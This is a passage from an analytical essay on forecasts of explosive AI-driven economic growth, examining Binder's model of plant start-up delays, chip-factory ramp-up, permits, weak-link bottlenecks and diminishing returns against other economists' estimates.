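At *a* = 0.8, the forecast of yearly doubling hardly depends on whether we guess that AI achieves twofold or threefold compression, but the faster forecasts depend on this guess more.

A threefold speedup seems reasonable for a copied chip factory, where eliminating every production round after the first would cut six to eight months to about three. It is less certain for a refinery, where workers may have to open the equipment, order parts and wait for them. Binder also assumes that production speeds up threefold, so that an advanced chip passes through the factory in 30 days instead of 90. If processing takes a fifth of the 90 days, as it did for Seagate's wafers, only 12 days would remain for the waiting, transport and other work that now take 72. Meeting that limit would require many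 more machines as well as better scheduling, and the extra machines would reduce *a*.

AI can't shorten start-up delays below certain physical minimums. Binder lists the curing of furnace linings, the conditioning of catalysts, the hardening of concrete, biological growth and the yield curves of chip factories. The first three take days or a few weeks, too little to affect an economy that doubles in a year. The yield curves don't really belong on the list, because although a wafer needs a minimum time to pass through the factory, the number of rounds it takes to raise the yield depends mostly on what the engineers know, as Intel's copied factories showed. Treating the whole curve as physical makes the model overestimate how long copied chip factories take to ramp up.

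Binder leaves out order queues, on the grounds that a long backlog for transformers or turbines doesn't mean they take long to build. This is mostly right for steady growth. Work on the transformer hasn't started while the order waits, so the wait ties up no capital, and a buyer who orders early enough loses nothing. A queue does tie up capital when an otherwise finished plant stands idle until its transformer arrives.

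Scarce equipment would limit growth during the transition, but the second model already includes this limit because no industry can produce more than its existing factories allow. Adding today's equipment queues would partly count the same shortage twice. However, the model leaves out the doubts about future demand that make queues last. It assumes a planner who knows future demand perfectly and expands transformer factories at once.

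Finally, Binder assumes that permits and other regulation take no time. This is a strong assumption, though its effect depends on when the permit is needed. An application that takes a year before groundbreaking postpones a project but leaves little capital idle, whereas an operating permit that arrives six months after completion idles the entire plant in the meantime. Governments that wanted to keep their checks while slowing growth as little as possible would do most of them before construction.

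### One industry's delay or everyone's

Chip factories have some of the longest start-up delays, and a reader asked Binder whether these delays would hold back the whole economy. Binder, replying as djbinder, argued that making chips takes only a small share of all physical capital and that the economy could make up for longer lead times by building more capacity.

The delay equation supports this. If different kinds of capital have different delays, the growth rate *g* equals *a* divided by the average of e^(*gτ*), weighted by each kind's share of the capital. With *a* = 0.8, if 2% of all capital has a two-year delay and the rest has none, growth falls only to 0.75, compared with 0.38 if all capital had the same two-year delay. The economy has to put about four and a half times as much capital into the delayed industry as it would without the delay, but the amount is still fairly small because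 the industry is small.

This works only if planners know two years ahead how many chips the economy will need. If they guess too low, the chip shortage will also delay robots and data centres in every other industry. Binder also assumes that the research needed to create AI and robotic workers is already finished, and that each worker needs about as much computing as a human brain. If they needed a thousand times more, Binder concedes, this could slow growth considerably until costs came down.

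### Copied plants and new designs

In the first two parts of Binder's series, every industry keeps its current production methods, and the economy grows by building more of the same plants. The relevant start-up delays are therefore those for copies of existing plants, such as the six to eight months at TSMC's first Arizona factory.

A fast-growing economy would build many copies of each design and could reuse what it learned from the first. Suppose the first plant takes 24 months to start up and each copy takes six. If the economy builds 32 plants in total, the average delay is 6.6 months. Software could also send a lesson from one plant to all the others the same day. Competing companies, though, would have less reason to share what they learned.

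But the lessons from the first plant may come too late. An economy that doubles every 14 months grows more than threefold in the 24 months that the plant takes to start up. During that time, builders have to either keep using the old design or build more plants to the new one before anyone knows its faults.

A new design that adds six months to the start-up of every plant has to raise *a* by a factor of e^(*g*/2) just to keep growth the same. If the existing delay is six months, the required improvement is about 35% in an economy with *a* = 0.8 and 76% in one with *a* = 2. A fast-growing economy would therefore have a stronger reason to freeze its designs than Intel ever had.

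The economy could avoid most of this loss by testing each new design in a single plant while the others kept using the old one. The others would switch once the test plant ran well. Only the test plant would sit idle for longer, but every other plant would have to wait for the improvement.

The first automated factories can't be copies of earlier ones, because nobody has yet built an economy's worth of factories that run without people. Robots could take over existing plants, using the human workers' tools and procedures, which would preserve much of what people have learned from running those plants. But robots would make mistakes that people don't, and some of those mistakes would show up only during production.

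New designs are a bigger problem for the third part of Binder's series, in which Binder looks for ways to grow faster without new technology. Binder considers removing offices and other things that exist only for human workers, running every plant as well as the best ones, building cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and using more labour and less machinery. Together these raise growth from 0.68 to 1.28 per year. Binder also considers bringing back methods from as early as 1947, when factories used more workers and less capital. The central estimate is between 1 and 2 per year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

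Most of these changes would turn a familiar plant into an unfamiliar one. A steel mill built to a 1947 recipe but staffed by robots would have no working original to copy, and its owners would have to rediscover which details mattered. Binder's start-up delays don't depend on how new a plant's design is. At a growth rate of 1.28, another six months of start-up on every plant would cancel out a 90% improvement in *a*. Cheaper machines that wear out sooner would need replacing more often, and each replacement would have to be installed and tested. Doubling in four to eight months therefore looks possible only after the economy has learned to run the new designs, while doubling in one to two years is much less demanding.

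### Weak links

Many economists doubt the forecasts for a reason that has little to do with start-up. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model production as a set of tasks that are all essential, so that total output depends mainly on the scarcest ones. They call these tasks *weak links*. If machines could do tasks that now make up a share *s* of the economy in unlimited amounts, and nothing else changed, output would rise by a factor of

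[1 / (1 − *s*)]^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*))

Here *σ* measures how easily one task can substitute for another, with 0 meaning not at all. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. At that value, unlimited automation of half of all labour, which is about a third of the economy, would raise output by less than a fifth.

In one simulation, automation continues as it has in American business generally, and growth reaches only about 2.5% a year by 2075. In another, the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, and growth approaches 10% by 2040 and explodes before 2060, provided that every essential task can eventually be automated. If 3% of tasks could never be automated, growth would eventually fall back to a low rate.

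Their model therefore allows the explosion that Binder forecasts, under the same condition. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) likewise says that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of weak links. Much of the dispute is about when that will happen. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes such bottlenecks. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor notes that Jones's fastest scenario now has growth of 13% by 2040, but expects at least 30% because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones considers.

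Binder replies that a few remaining human tasks would not limit growth for a long time. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. Jones and Tonetti's formula gives only a 3.6-fold gain from automating 95% of the economy, because it leaves the output of the remaining 5% unchanged. The difference comes largely from Binder's assumption that freed workers move to the remaining tasks.

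Whether workers could move depends on the task. Jones and Tonetti's examples of lasting human work include running a kindergarten, playing professional sport and rewiring a renovated building. Binder's forecast counts physical output, and an economy can build steelworks without more kindergartens or football matches, though it does need wiring. Commissioning could be a similar weak link, since a shortage of people who could install equipment delayed TSMC's first Arizona factory. If robots could do everything except start a plant, the number of trained commissioning crews would limit how many plants could open each year. Training more crews would raise that limit, but crews need practice on real plants.

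### Diminishing returns and longer lead times

In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth*, Hammond expects AI to speed up growth, but by orders of magnitude less than forecasts of explosive growth predict. Hammond criticises earlier forecasts for relying on growth models in which output keeps rising in proportion to capital. Binder's input-output model and the delay equation make the same assumption, since the delay equation keeps *a* constant however large the economy becomes.

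Binder tests one way *a* could fall, by making mining and drilling more expensive. If they needed twice as much capital, growth without delays would drop from 0.79 to about 0.70. Oil would run short after a few doublings, and an economy powered by solar panels and batteries would grow at only 0.45, at the costs expected for 2030. The effects of such obstacles and of delays don't simply add up, because delays reduce growth by a smaller percentage in a slower economy. A six-month delay cuts the growth rate by 17% at *a* = 0.45, compared with 26% at *a* = 0.8.

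The delay may also lengthen as projects get larger. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out that AI companies could at first rent the chips they needed almost immediately, then had to negotiate purchases and wait for delivery, and now need new data centres and chip factories that take years to build. An economy can avoid some of this added delay by building more plants of the same size instead of larger ones, but that doesn't help a developer that wants one enormous training cluster.

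Denain and Rivière expect that if demand for capable robots suddenly became almost unlimited at the end of 2027, companies would spend much of 2028 building factories, leaving only about two years of full-speed production before the end of 2030. They think the world could plausibly be making 5 to 10 million humanoid robots a year by then. They leave out robots that build more robots, so their estimate describes the first round of expansion better than the growth that might follow.

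Historical cases show that start-up delays don't rule out very fast growth in a single industry. During the Second World War, American output of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year and output of synthetic rubber more than fourfold. But these industries could take steel, machines and workers from the rest of the economy. If every industry grows at once, the economy has to make and start up all the machines it needs.
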